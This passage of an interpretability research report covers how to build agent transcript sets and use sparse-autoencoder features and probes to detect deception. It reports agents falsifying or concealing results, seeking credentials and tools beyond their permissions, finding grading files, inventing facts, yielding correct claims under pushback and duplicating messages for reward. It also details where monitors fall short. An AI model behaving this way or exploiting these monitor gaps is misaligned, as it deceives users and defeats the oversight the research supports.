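A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares the agent's reports with the record of what its tools did. It uses three labels:

- *Falsification* is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
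- *Concealment* is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew, in a report that seems complete or should have included it.
- *Equivocation* is vague or evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already seen.

The judge also tracks when the agent learned something. If the agent sends a command in one turn, the result counts as known only from the next turn. Each run receives three separate judgements, and at least two must agree.

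Across the nine models, the judge reached a clear verdict on 4,080 runs with pressure and found deception in 424, or about 10%. The rate ranged from 0 of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type, 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. These figures cover only the runs with pressure, so they don't show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

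The definition of falsification is a problem for labelling intent features because, unlike the definitions of concealment and equivocation, it doesn't require evidence that the agent knew the truth before it spoke. An agent that falsely reports success out of carelessness can get the same label as one that has read the error message and lies about it. Researchers should separate these cases before showing any of them to an explainer.

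Researchers building a transcript set should also check that any scheduled pressure reached the model. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks with an authority notice scheduled for turn 15, but Gemini 3.8 Flash received it in 9 of them, because many runs ended before then. In four of the six deceptive runs in that test, the model never received the notice.

### Synthetic dialogues and the probe test

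Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so Zhang and colleagues also created synthetic ones. They wrote 12 templates, each with a user's request, a source of pressure and a set of facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash turned these into deceptive dialogues and honest counterparts, invented the tool outputs and marked the relevant passages.

This is an easy way to get *contrastive pairs*, in which the two texts differ mainly in the concept under study. But 12 templates cover few situations, and a feature for one template's subject could be mistaken for a feature for deception. The invented tool outputs may also be tidier than real ones, which tend to be full of irrelevant detail.

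Zhang and colleagues then fed the real and synthetic transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model. They trained one probe per label on its layer 27 activations and tested the probes on real Gemini runs.

| Target | Deceptive / other runs | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

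The AUC for falsification is high, but the false-alarm rates are per turn, and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. The test also provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation, since 37 of the 39 deceptive runs were falsification. Gemini models wrote the synthetic dialogues, judged the real runs and produced the runs in the test, so the probes may partly have learned what Gemini models write and label as deception.

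### When the model notices the test

A drawback of staged scenarios is that the model may realize it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its automated audits, where one model puts another through invented scenarios. It removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing, then checked the rest using its activation verbalizer and the model's own words. Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were unclear. In internal Claude Code sessions, the figure was 7 of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%.

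The comparison is imperfect because the verbalizer can invent details and the Claude Code sessions involved lower stakes, but the gap is large enough to make a label wrong. If a researcher compared staged lies with ordinary honest sessions, a feature meaning "this is a test" would be much more active on the lies, and an explainer given those passages could easily label it "deception".

Honest runs of the same staged tasks are useful comparisons because they are tests too. Matched runs without pressure may not be enough, though, because the pressure itself can reveal that the task is a test. Anthropic found especially high awareness of being tested in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing, which are the kinds of scenarios people write to tempt a model. A better comparison is a run in which the agent faces the same pressure and reports honestly.

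Developers can also make staged cases more realistic by starting from real ones. Anthropic took internal Claude Code transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action, and let the model continue each one several times. Some continuations end well and others end badly. The same method would work for cover-ups, but developers would need at least a few real cases to start from.

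### Replaying another model's transcript

An SAE describes the activations of one model. About 69% of SWE-chat comes from Claude Code, and outsiders can't record the activations of Claude models. They can only *replay* the transcripts, which means feeding the finished text through an open-weight model and recording that model's activations, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Running a model on its own transcript reproduces the activations it had when it generated the text, apart from small rounding differences, because the activations at each token depend only on the model's weights and the text so far. The transcript has to be complete, including the system prompt and any reasoning that the user didn't see.

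When the transcript comes from another model, the activations come from a model that is reading the actions rather than choosing them. In the invented log from the first section, the agent edits a test at step 7 instead of repairing the date code. If the replaying model would almost certainly have repaired the code, its planning features just before step 7 may represent the repair. But the next action in the transcript is the test edit, so the explainer may label a feature for fixing dates as "planning to cheat".

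Transcripts often omit the writer's hidden reasoning as well, so the reader may lack information the writer had. Steering the reader can't show what caused the writer's action, because a different network produced that action.

Replay does preserve some information. The reader has to infer what the writer is doing to predict the next words, so it may well represent that the writer is hiding a failure. The AgentDecept probes are consistent with this, but Zhang and colleagues had no probes on the writers' own activations for comparison, so their results don't show how much information replay loses. Replayed transcripts are reasonable evidence for features that recognise deception, but researchers studying planning features need transcripts that the model under study wrote itself.

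A simple check is to measure the probability the replaying model assigned to each action. If it gave the edit at step 7 a probability of 1%, its earlier activations provide little evidence about planning that edit. The researcher could instead cut the transcript before step 7 and let the replaying model continue from there, so that the decision and the activations come from the same model.

### A set of 10,000 transcripts

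Suppose a team wants to label intent and planning features in an open-weight model that can use tools. It could build the following set.

| Part | Transcripts | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDecept tasks with pressure, five runs of each | 2,385 | The model under study |
| The same tasks without pressure, five runs of each | 2,385 | The model under study |
| Ordinary benchmark tasks | 1,730 | The model under study |
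| SWE-chat sessions | 2,000 | Other models |
| Reviewed MALT runs, natural misbehaviour and benign | 500 | Other models |
| Synthetic pairs for concealment and equivocation | 1,000 | A language model, as fiction |

The model under study writes 6,500 of these transcripts, which leaves 3,500 for replay. If it deceives at the average AgentDecept rate, its transcripts will include about 250 deceptive runs, with about 40 cases of concealment and perhaps one of equivocation. Because those two types will be rare, the synthetic pairs concentrate on them. The pairs should use far more than 12 templates.

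The other 2,100 or so runs with pressure are at least as valuable. They contain the same threats, broken files and awkward instructions, but their reports are honest, so they can later serve as *hard negatives*, texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it. Some tasks will produce both a lie and an honest report across their five runs, and these give the closest comparisons. A person should check a sample from both groups, since the judge can miss a lie.

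The SWE-chat sessions show what features do in ordinary use. At Transluce's rates, about 690 of the 2,000 sessions would contain some overselling, 36 of them severely, so the team should judge each session separately rather than treat the whole set as honest. It should also take no more than about 20 sessions from any one user.

Every transcript needs a role mask and a record of its source, the model that wrote it, the original task and whether the pressure arrived. When the team sets some transcripts aside to test labels, it should keep all runs of the same original task together. The 477 variants come from only 257 tasks, so if a task's runs were split, a label could score well because the test repeats a familiar request.

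Before running the full set, the team should run each task with pressure once. If the model behaves like Claude Opus 5, which had no deceptive verdicts in 472 runs, its true rate of deception is probably below 0.6%, and all 2,385 runs would probably yield about 15 lies at most. It would then make more sense to study a different model, or to have this one continue other models' transcripts from just before a lie.

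## Recording activations over long transcripts

The team runs each transcript through the model and records which features are active on every token. Standard pipelines do this with short, unrelated pieces of text, but an agent transcript needs different handling because it is one long text whose parts depend on each other.

### Reading the whole transcript

In the invented log from the first section, the reply at step 10 is false because of steps 5 and 7. If the model reads only step 10, its activations can't reflect the edited test. In a real log, the edit and the reply might be 30,000 tokens apart, so the model should read everything before the token being recorded.

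In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-235B-A22B agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They ran the transcripts, which averaged about 50,000 tokens, through Gemma 3 27B in chunks of 1,024 tokens, with a new chunk starting every 512 tokens. A feature's value could therefore depend on at most 1,023 earlier tokens, or about 2% of a typical game. If an agent broke a promise 5,000 tokens after making it, no chunk containing the betrayal would also include the promise.

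Reading the whole transcript takes only one pass, since each token's activation depends only on the text so far. Splitting the transcript into overlapping chunks makes the model process almost every token twice. The main obstacle to a single pass is memory, because the model has to keep intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Researchers can feed in the transcript a few thousand tokens at a time and keep those results, so each new block can use everything before it.

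The team should also save the agent's exact input at each step and record activations from that, because the saved log can contain text that was no longer in the input. Some agent software replaces old steps with a summary when the transcript gets too long, and some removes the agent's earlier reasoning before each new turn.

### Tagging tokens by role

Yan and colleagues gave every token a role and analysed only the tokens the agent had written, leaving out the system prompt, game updates and tool responses. Gemma still processed all of this text, since a role mask affects only which recorded values the researchers use later.

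A single role for the agent is probably too broad. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes SAEs for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Goodfire found that the mix of active features changed sharply between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. The boundaries differed slightly from those a reader would draw. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and steering worked only after this stock opening, as though the opening were part of the prompt.

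Goodfire also found *attention sinks*, tokens with far higher average activity than normal, near the end of the opening. They could appear among a feature's strongest examples regardless of what the feature means, so researchers should check whether those examples cluster at the start of turns.

The control tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends need their own tag. Researchers often discard special tokens, and in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded the ones for padding and for the start and end of a text. But in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the features most closely tied to refusal in a small chat model were active on control tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused.

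A model uses the activation at one token to predict the next, so it predicts the first word of its turn at the control token before that word. A mask that kept only the agent's own words would discard the activations where the model begins to select an action. A practical set of tags is therefore system, user, agent reasoning, agent tool call, agent reply, tool output and control token.

### What to store and how much space it takes

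For each token, the team stores the transcript number, token position, step number and role. It also stores each active feature's index and strength, up to a limit on the number of features. The position and step number let researchers return to the original passage and choose how much of it to show the explainer.

Yan and colleagues used an SAE with about 262,000 features and stored 6,029,159,605 values. Their descriptions of the study give the limit as either 100 or 250 features per token. If every token had filled all 250 places, the number of tokens would be

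6,029,159,605 / 250 ≈ 24 million.

This is a minimum, because a token with fewer active features takes up fewer places. The team summarised 36 games from each of 50 training batches, or 1,800 games. At about 50,000 tokens per game, that is about 90 million tokens, with an average of 67 stored values per token. This average is plausible, because McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, designed the SAEs for this layer to have about 10, 50 or 150 active features per token, and Yan and colleagues chose a medium one.

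This storage estimate assumes that each value needs 4 bytes for the feature's index and 2 for its strength. Each token needs another 11 bytes for information about the token. The raw activation has 5,376 numbers of 2 bytes each.

| What the team stores | Bytes per token | Total for 90 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, 67 on average | 413 | 37 GB |
| 250 features on every token | 1,511 | 136 GB |
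| Raw activation from one layer | 10,752 | 970 GB |
| All 262,000 features, including zeros | 524,288 | 47 TB |

If the 10,000 transcripts described in the previous section were as long as the Diplomacy games, they would total 500 million tokens. Storing the active features would take about 207 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The raw activations would take about 5.4 TB.

Raw activations are worth keeping if the team might try a second SAE, because stored features are useful only for the SAE that produced them. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 100 TiB of activations for each layer and site they studied in Gemma 2 9B. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

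### Summarising a transcript in one number

To find the transcripts in which a feature is most active, researchers have to reduce its thousands of activation values in each transcript to one number. They usually use the maximum, the mean or the share of tokens on which the feature is active. These measures can rank transcripts completely differently, as in this invented example of one feature in three transcripts, each with 1,000 tokens written by the agent.

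| Transcript | Activity | Maximum | Mean | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strength 40 on 2 tokens | **40** | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| B | Strength 1 on 300 tokens | 1 | 0.3 | **30%** |
| C | Strength 10 on 50 tokens | 10 | **0.5** | 5% |

Transcript A might contain a single false sentence in an otherwise honest report. The weak but constant activity in B looks more like a response to the subject or setting. C could contain a longer episode, such as an agent working out how to hide a failure. The maximum is the best starting point for finding brief acts of deception, because activity as brief as A's barely affects the mean or the share.

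When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training, it flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

A feature's maximum activation tends to be higher in longer transcripts because the feature has more chances to reach a high value by accident. Suppose the chance of an accidental high value is 1 in 100,000 on any token. If the tokens were independent, about 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens would contain at least one such value, compared with 39% of those with 50,000. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing transcripts of similar length or by taking the maximum within each step.

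Yan and colleagues also used the sum and recorded whether the feature was active at all. The sum depends even more on transcript length. If transcript B were ten times as long with the same pattern, its mean would still be 0.3, but its sum would rise from 300 to 3,000, well above C's 500. The team wanted to know which features changed during training and found that about 60% of features became more active. Real changes in behaviour could explain this, but so could longer transcripts if the team used sums.

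In their tests, the sum combined with a rank correlation gave the highest share of useful results. They still kept all the summaries because each one picked out different kinds of features. Every summary can be computed from the stored values, so there is little reason to choose only one.

### Keeping one log from filling the list

Agents often repeat themselves. Suppose an agent tries to connect to a broken database 200 times and writes the same apology after each failure. A feature for admitting mistakes reaches a strength of 30 on every apology, but at most 25 in 60 other transcripts. The 40 strongest examples would then all come from this one transcript, so the explainer would probably label the feature "database connection errors". The label would also score well on test passages from the same transcript.

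A limit of two examples per transcript fixes this. The list would then contain two apologies from the repetitive log and 38 passages from at least 19 other transcripts. The program has to apply the limit while it builds the list, because keeping the 40 strongest examples first and then removing the repeats would leave only two.

Long tool outputs cause a similar problem. If a tool returns a 20,000-token file of fraud complaints, a feature related to fraud may be active hundreds of times on text the agent only read. The per-transcript limit would reduce this to two examples, but other transcripts may contain similar files. With a separate list for each role, passages from tools can't displace the agent's own words.

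Text shared across transcripts can also produce duplicate examples despite the per-transcript limit. If every run begins with the same system prompt, the 40 strongest examples could be the same sentence from 40 transcripts. The program should therefore remove identical or nearly identical passages and limit the number of examples from each original task.

In a list of 40 passages, a team could reserve ten places each for reasoning, tool calls, replies and text the agent read but didn't write. If a feature has no strong examples in one of these groups, those places should stay empty. A feature that is active only on tool outputs is unlikely to represent the agent's intent, and filling the empty places with weak passages from the agent's replies would hide this pattern.

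These limits replace some of the strongest examples with weaker ones. If a feature is strongly active in only three transcripts, a limit of two per transcript leaves just six strong examples. Raising the limit would add passages but no new situations, so the team should look for more transcripts or treat the label as uncertain.

### Whether the dictionary fits the transcripts

All of these measurements depend on the SAE. If its training text contained few examples of a concept, the SAE may have no clear feature for it, and better recording won't help.

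Kissane and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on its activations, each with 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens. The text for one came from the Pile, a general collection, and the text for the other came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE could reproduce.

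| Training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, by about six percentage points. The difference was much larger for refusal. The team computed a *refusal direction*, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from a few features. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. The Pile SAE's most relevant features were also hard to interpret, and one was often active on line breaks in chemistry text.

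Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for a small SAE to learn a separate feature for them. An agent hiding a failed test is probably even rarer in general text. A larger SAE might have room for such concepts, but the team didn't test this. They studied only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of training text and model version.

Using only one SAE is a limitation because chance affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* describes SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. If a concealment feature appears in one SAE but not in another, the cause may be chance rather than the training text.

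Features can also behave differently on unfamiliar text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that Gemma 2 features that detect whether a question can be answered generalised inconsistently to new kinds of data.

SAEs may also work less well on long transcripts. In tests on GPT-2, SAEs trained on short passages worked well up to their training length and got worse beyond it. Informal tests suggest that this is less of a problem for models such as Pythia, which handle word positions differently, so it may be less of a problem for current models too. But a 50,000-token transcript is far longer than the passages researchers usually use to train or test SAEs.

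The available SAEs come from quite different kinds of text.

| SAE | Model | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, base version | Gemma 3 | Text like the model's original training data |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat version | Gemma 3, chat version | The same, then Gemma's replies to prompts from two public chat collections |
| Goodfire, general | DeepSeek R1 | A custom reasoning dataset |
| Goodfire, mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | OpenR1-Math |
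| Anthropic | A version of Mythos Preview saved during post-training | Not given in its description of the SAE |

Google DeepMind (2025) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to study, among other things, differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Researchers want concealment features for a similar purpose, but the SAEs were trained on general text and chat. McDougall and colleagues also measured reconstruction quality on passages of 1,024 tokens. The chunks in the Diplomacy study were the same length, which kept the SAE within its tested range but left out the text before each chunk. Yan and colleagues list SAEs with longer context as future work.

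Goodfire's SAEs should be better suited to an agent's reasoning, because they learned features for behaviour such as *backtracking*, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. But their training data consists of difficult problems, so it probably contains few tool calls or outputs. R1 is also too large for most independent researchers to run. Goodfire therefore published the examples that activate each feature most strongly, but these can't show how the feature behaves on an agent transcript.

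Anthropic trained its SAE on a version of the model that was already learning to act as an assistant and agent. This may help, but Kissane and colleagues found that the text used to train the SAE mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on a base model's activations over conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations over the Pile. Anthropic also studied several early versions of Mythos Preview, and an SAE trained on one may fit the others less well.

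### Checking reconstruction by role and position

A team can test the fit before it labels anything. The standard measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

As before, x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the average every time scores 1. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the conversation SAE scored about 0.19 on conversations and the Pile SAE about 0.25.

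A single score for the whole transcript could hide a serious problem in one part of it. The team should calculate the FVU separately for each role and range of positions, using that group's average activation. It should also leave out attention sinks, whose large values could dominate both sums. The results might look like this invented example.

| Role | First 1,000 tokens | 1,001 to 10,000 | After 10,000 |
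|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agent tool calls | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Tool output | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The SAE reconstructs tool calls badly at every position, which suggests that its training text contained too few of them. Its errors on tool outputs grow with position. This might be because of the transcript's length, or because the later outputs are harder to reconstruct, for example if the agent reads files early and error logs later.

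The team can test whether transcript length is causing the error by recording the same passage twice, once after the full transcript and once after only the previous 1,000 tokens. If the error is much higher with the full transcript, length is probably the problem. The comparison also helps find intent features, which should be active on the false reply at step 10 only when the earlier steps are in the context.

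A low FVU doesn't guarantee that the SAE captures a particular concept well. The Pile SAE reproduced 75% of the variation in conversations but represented refusal poorly. The team should test the SAE on the concept it cares about, using the method from the refusal study. For deception, it would average the difference between activations on deceptive and honest reports of the same task, do the same with the SAE's reconstructions, and compare the two directions. If they differ greatly, the SAE has lost much of the information that separates the reports.

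Researchers can also replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the agent's next words. This can reveal small errors that matter. Lieberum and colleagues found that errors in the *residual stream*, the main channel carrying information between layers, harmed predictions more than errors in the output of a single component.

If the SAE fails these checks, the team can continue training it on agent transcripts, much as McDougall and colleagues adapted their base SAEs to chat. The 10,000-transcript set would provide about 500 million tokens, slightly more than Kissane and colleagues used for each SAE, although Lieberum and colleagues used between 4 and 16 billion for theirs. This training should exclude the transcripts reserved for testing labels. The team would also need to recheck existing labels, because a feature's meaning can change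 during training even though its number stays the same.

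## Selecting candidate features for intent and concealment

The SAE in the Diplomacy study has about 262,000 features, and most of them have nothing to do with intent. Short-window labels for all of them would cost about $52 at the price Paulo and colleagues paid. But checking those labels at five minutes per feature would take one researcher about 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 years of full-time work. A team therefore needs a shortlist of perhaps 100 features.

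When selecting candidate features, it is safer to start from the activations than to search existing labels for words such as "deception". Searching labels is the quickest method, but DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most of the features it returned stayed inactive when the model lied.

### Ranking features with contrastive pairs

One way is to collect contrastive pairs and look for features that are more active on the text with the concept. If dᵢ is a feature's activity on the deceptive text of pair i minus its activity on the honest one, the average difference d̄ shows how large the gap is. The *t-statistic* also takes account of how much the gap varies between pairs:

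t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. The two measures can give different results, as in this invented example with 100 pairs.

| Feature | Average difference | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6.0** | 40 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | **10.0** |

Feature A has the largest average difference, but a few extreme pairs could account for all of it. Feature C has a small, almost constant difference, which might come from a single word that appears in every deceptive text. Feature B could be the most useful of the three even though neither measure ranks it first, so it is worth reading examples for features well down both lists.

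More features pass a test by chance when the dictionary is large. If none of 262,144 features were connected to deception, about 13,000 would still pass at the usual 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of features, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00000019.

### Anthropic's monitoring pipeline

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrastive pairs as the first stage of a system for finding suspicious transcripts during training.

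1. Anthropic chose a list of concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress.
2. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts, and Anthropic used them to identify matching SAE features.
3. Researchers added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.
4. At intervals during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, they sampled transcripts and calculated each feature's maximum activation in each one.
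5. They flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile of a *calibration set*, a collection of transcripts used for reference.
6. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.
7. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

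The third step matters because a list of sinister concepts misses much of what drives an agent's behavior. In one coding session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to submit a signed change, but the model didn't have the necessary credentials. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model began searching for credentials it had not been given. Anthropic found active features for security risks, persisting after a failure, trying a fallback method and finding a reward. Contrastive pairs about deception would probably miss the last three, even though those three are closer to the model's goal.

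A role mask could handle part of the sixth step by limiting the maximum to tokens the agent wrote. But the mask would still include any fiction the agent writes and any reasoning in which it discusses what it has read, so the clustering is still necessary.

Removing whole clusters can also lose real cases. If an agent reads a document about how its work will be graded and then uses it to cheat, the transcript might be in a cluster labelled "reading about grading". Researchers should read a few transcripts from every cluster they discard.

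### How many transcripts get flagged

A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. In 100,000 such transcripts, each feature would produce about 1,000 flags even if none contained misbehaviour.

The total grows quickly with the number of features. If 50 features were independent of one another, the share of transcripts with at least one flag would be

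1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or just over 39%. Real features overlap, since a transcript that activates one secrecy feature will often activate another. If the 50 features formed ten groups whose members always flagged the same transcripts, the total would be about 10%.

A stricter threshold for each feature lowers the combined flag rate but needs a much larger calibration set. To keep the combined rate for 50 independent features at 1%, each feature could flag only 0.02% of transcripts. In a calibration set of 10,000, only two transcripts would be above the threshold, so its value would depend heavily on which transcripts happened to be sampled.

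When the behaviour is rare, most flags will be false alarms. As an earlier section described, Mythos Preview tried to get round limits on its network access in about 0.05% of training episodes. At that rate, 100,000 transcripts would contain about 50 cases. If a feature flagged 40 of them and 1% of the other transcripts, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

The calibration set can also contain the behaviour. Suppose 5% of its transcripts include a cover-up, and the feature is always more active on those than on the others. The 99th percentile then falls among the cover-ups, and the flag catches only the fifth of them with the highest activation. This could easily happen with overselling, which Transluce found in about a third of SWE-chat sessions. For common behaviours, a team should set the threshold using transcripts that a person has checked.

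### Three flagged episodes

Anthropic published three of the episodes the pipeline found. In the first, Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored, and a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active. The model eventually found files containing the grading criteria.

The second episode was a task in a web browser. The model concluded that it couldn't finish the task with the tools provided, so it looked for another way to run commands and used an application outside those tools. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it considered and carried out this plan.

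The third is the earlier episode in which a guilt feature was active while the model emptied files because it had no tool to delete them. Anthropic worried about rewarding this workaround in training, because rewarding an action the model represents as wrong might make the model more willing to ignore instructions elsewhere.

Like the permission case, these episodes are useful leads, but they can't confirm the labels because they don't show how often the same features are active where the labels don't apply. The first label also fits its episode loosely, since the model was looking for files and hadn't manipulated anyone. An explainer that saw 40 similar passages might instead produce the label "looking for how the work will be scored". Flagged transcripts are therefore good material for writing new labels, including for features that already have one.

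Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, but it never used feature activity as a direct training signal. This also protects the labels, because a model trained to keep a feature inactive might learn to behave the same way without activating it.

### Starting from suspicious transcripts

Anthropic used the same basic method for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, it also tried working in the opposite direction, starting from transcripts that other monitors had flagged for concerning behaviour. A Claude-based investigator looked for places in these transcripts where the model's internal representations didn't match its stated reasoning. It could look up feature activity on every token, follow a feature through the transcript, read the examples where it was most active, and search all the active features.

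In the most notable pattern, the model was dishonest even though its activations suggested that it had the correct information. In one case, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description, and its reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, even though a "missing attachment" feature was active at the time. In other cases, a "not legitimate" feature became active as the model gave up a correct claim because the user disagreed.

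A list of deception concepts would not include "missing attachment", and the feature should also be active in many honest conversations where someone forgets to attach a file. It is evidence of dishonesty only when the model also invents a description of the file. This suggests that a shortlist should include ordinary factual features, such as ones for failed tests, empty search results and missing files, because they can show whether the model represented the facts its reply contradicts.

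Anthropic also tested a method that doesn't need a shortlist of SAE features. It sampled 50 random tokens from the agent's turns in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, used an activation verbalizer to describe the activations, and had another model search the descriptions for reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions contained such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the agent never wrote about it. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the exact rate and thinks it may be too low because the sample covers so few tokens. If such reasoning were present at 1% of the agent's tokens, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time.

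By the time Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the investigator was reading the verbalizer's descriptions. Anthropic used this approach again for Claude Opus 5 in July, mostly on an early version of the model. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The main themes included treating the task as a graded test, awareness that an action was destructive or out of scope, awareness of inventing facts, and assuming that a user had approved something they had not.

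In one Opus 5 example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that adding two charges would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to note the overlap, while descriptions of its activations at the same tokens included the idea that a grader might be lenient. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

To label features, a team could use these descriptions to collect tokens where the verbalizer mentions hiding something, then rank SAE features by how much more active they are on those tokens than on others from the same agent. This requires a verbalizer trained for the model under study. Starting from flagged transcripts also limits the search to behaviour that other monitors can already detect, while a feature-based flag is more likely to find behaviour those monitors miss.

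### Features that change during training

In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed as the agent learned the game, rather than starting with a list of concepts. They used two training runs of 25 steps each, one in which the agent improved and one in which its performance levelled off. Each step produced 128 games, for a total of 6,400, and the main analysis used 900 from the successful run.

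For each feature, the team calculated a *Spearman rank correlation* between its activity in a game and the training step. This measure uses only the order of the values:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a feature's activity at five successive steps is 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9, its ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two of these ranks differ from their step numbers by one, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The team also used a second measure, based on a curve that can only rise or only fall. Applying both measures to each of the four ways of summarising a game gave eight scores per feature.

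The highest-scoring features then went through a process called *Meta-Autointerp*. A language model explained each feature and rated from 1 to 5 how interesting it was for understanding the agent. The team dropped features rated below 3, and a language model grouped those with similar contexts and behaviour into *Meta-Features*. For each group, it wrote a description and a hypothesis, such as "increases with training".

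One group consisted of four features related to Napoleon, empires and royal titles. The agent played France and increasingly adopted an imperial persona during training. Features for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13. Four related features rising together suggest a change in the agent's behavior more strongly than a single feature would.

The search also found reward hacking that the team hadn't been looking for. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, and a feature showed that it had begun sending duplicates. It had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both.

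Comparing the two runs produced another candidate. The team trained a classifier on 20 features to predict which run a game came from. Its AUC was at least 0.8 from step 6 and nearly perfect after step 9, when the rewards also began to diverge. A single feature, for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game, accounted for the early signal. Yan and colleagues present this as an early warning of a bad run. But with only one run of each kind, the classifier could have used any difference in behavior to distinguish them, and two successful runs would probably have diverged too.

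### Testing whether the hypotheses help

Yan and colleagues checked their hypotheses in several ways, and the results conflict. They compared single SAE features and Meta-Features with a method that uses no features, in which language models summarised the games and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. In a separate test, language models read two passages of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one. A hypothesis passed if the models answered significantly more accurately when shown it.

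| Source | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Passed the language-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% |
| Meta-Features | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 45% |

The developers liked the hypotheses from summaries best, and those did worst on the language-model test. But that test favoured features, because one passage in each pair came from text on which the feature was active (or, for summaries, from text cited as an example), while the other was random. A judge told that imperial role-play increases with training could choose the passage with an emperor in it. When the team chose both passages at random, the average improvement from feature hypotheses fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points, so this bias can't explain the whole effect. The average is still far below the 53 points for the best Meta-Feature.

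Meta-Features may also have had an advantage because their descriptions were easier to apply. The grouping prompt asked for three to five sentences with concrete words and phrases to look for. The filter for interesting features mattered less, since Meta-Features passed about as often without it.

In the second study, 32 people compared early and late passages, with and without a hypothesis, and gave 277 responses in total. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce.

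| Hypothesis | Source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres of control | SAE | 100% |
| Increasing focus on Germany as an enemy | Summaries | 89% |
| Imperial role-play | SAE | 83% |
| Machiavellian self-reflection | SAE | 60% |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% |
| Increasing diplomatic deception | Summaries | 25% |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages | SAE | 20% |

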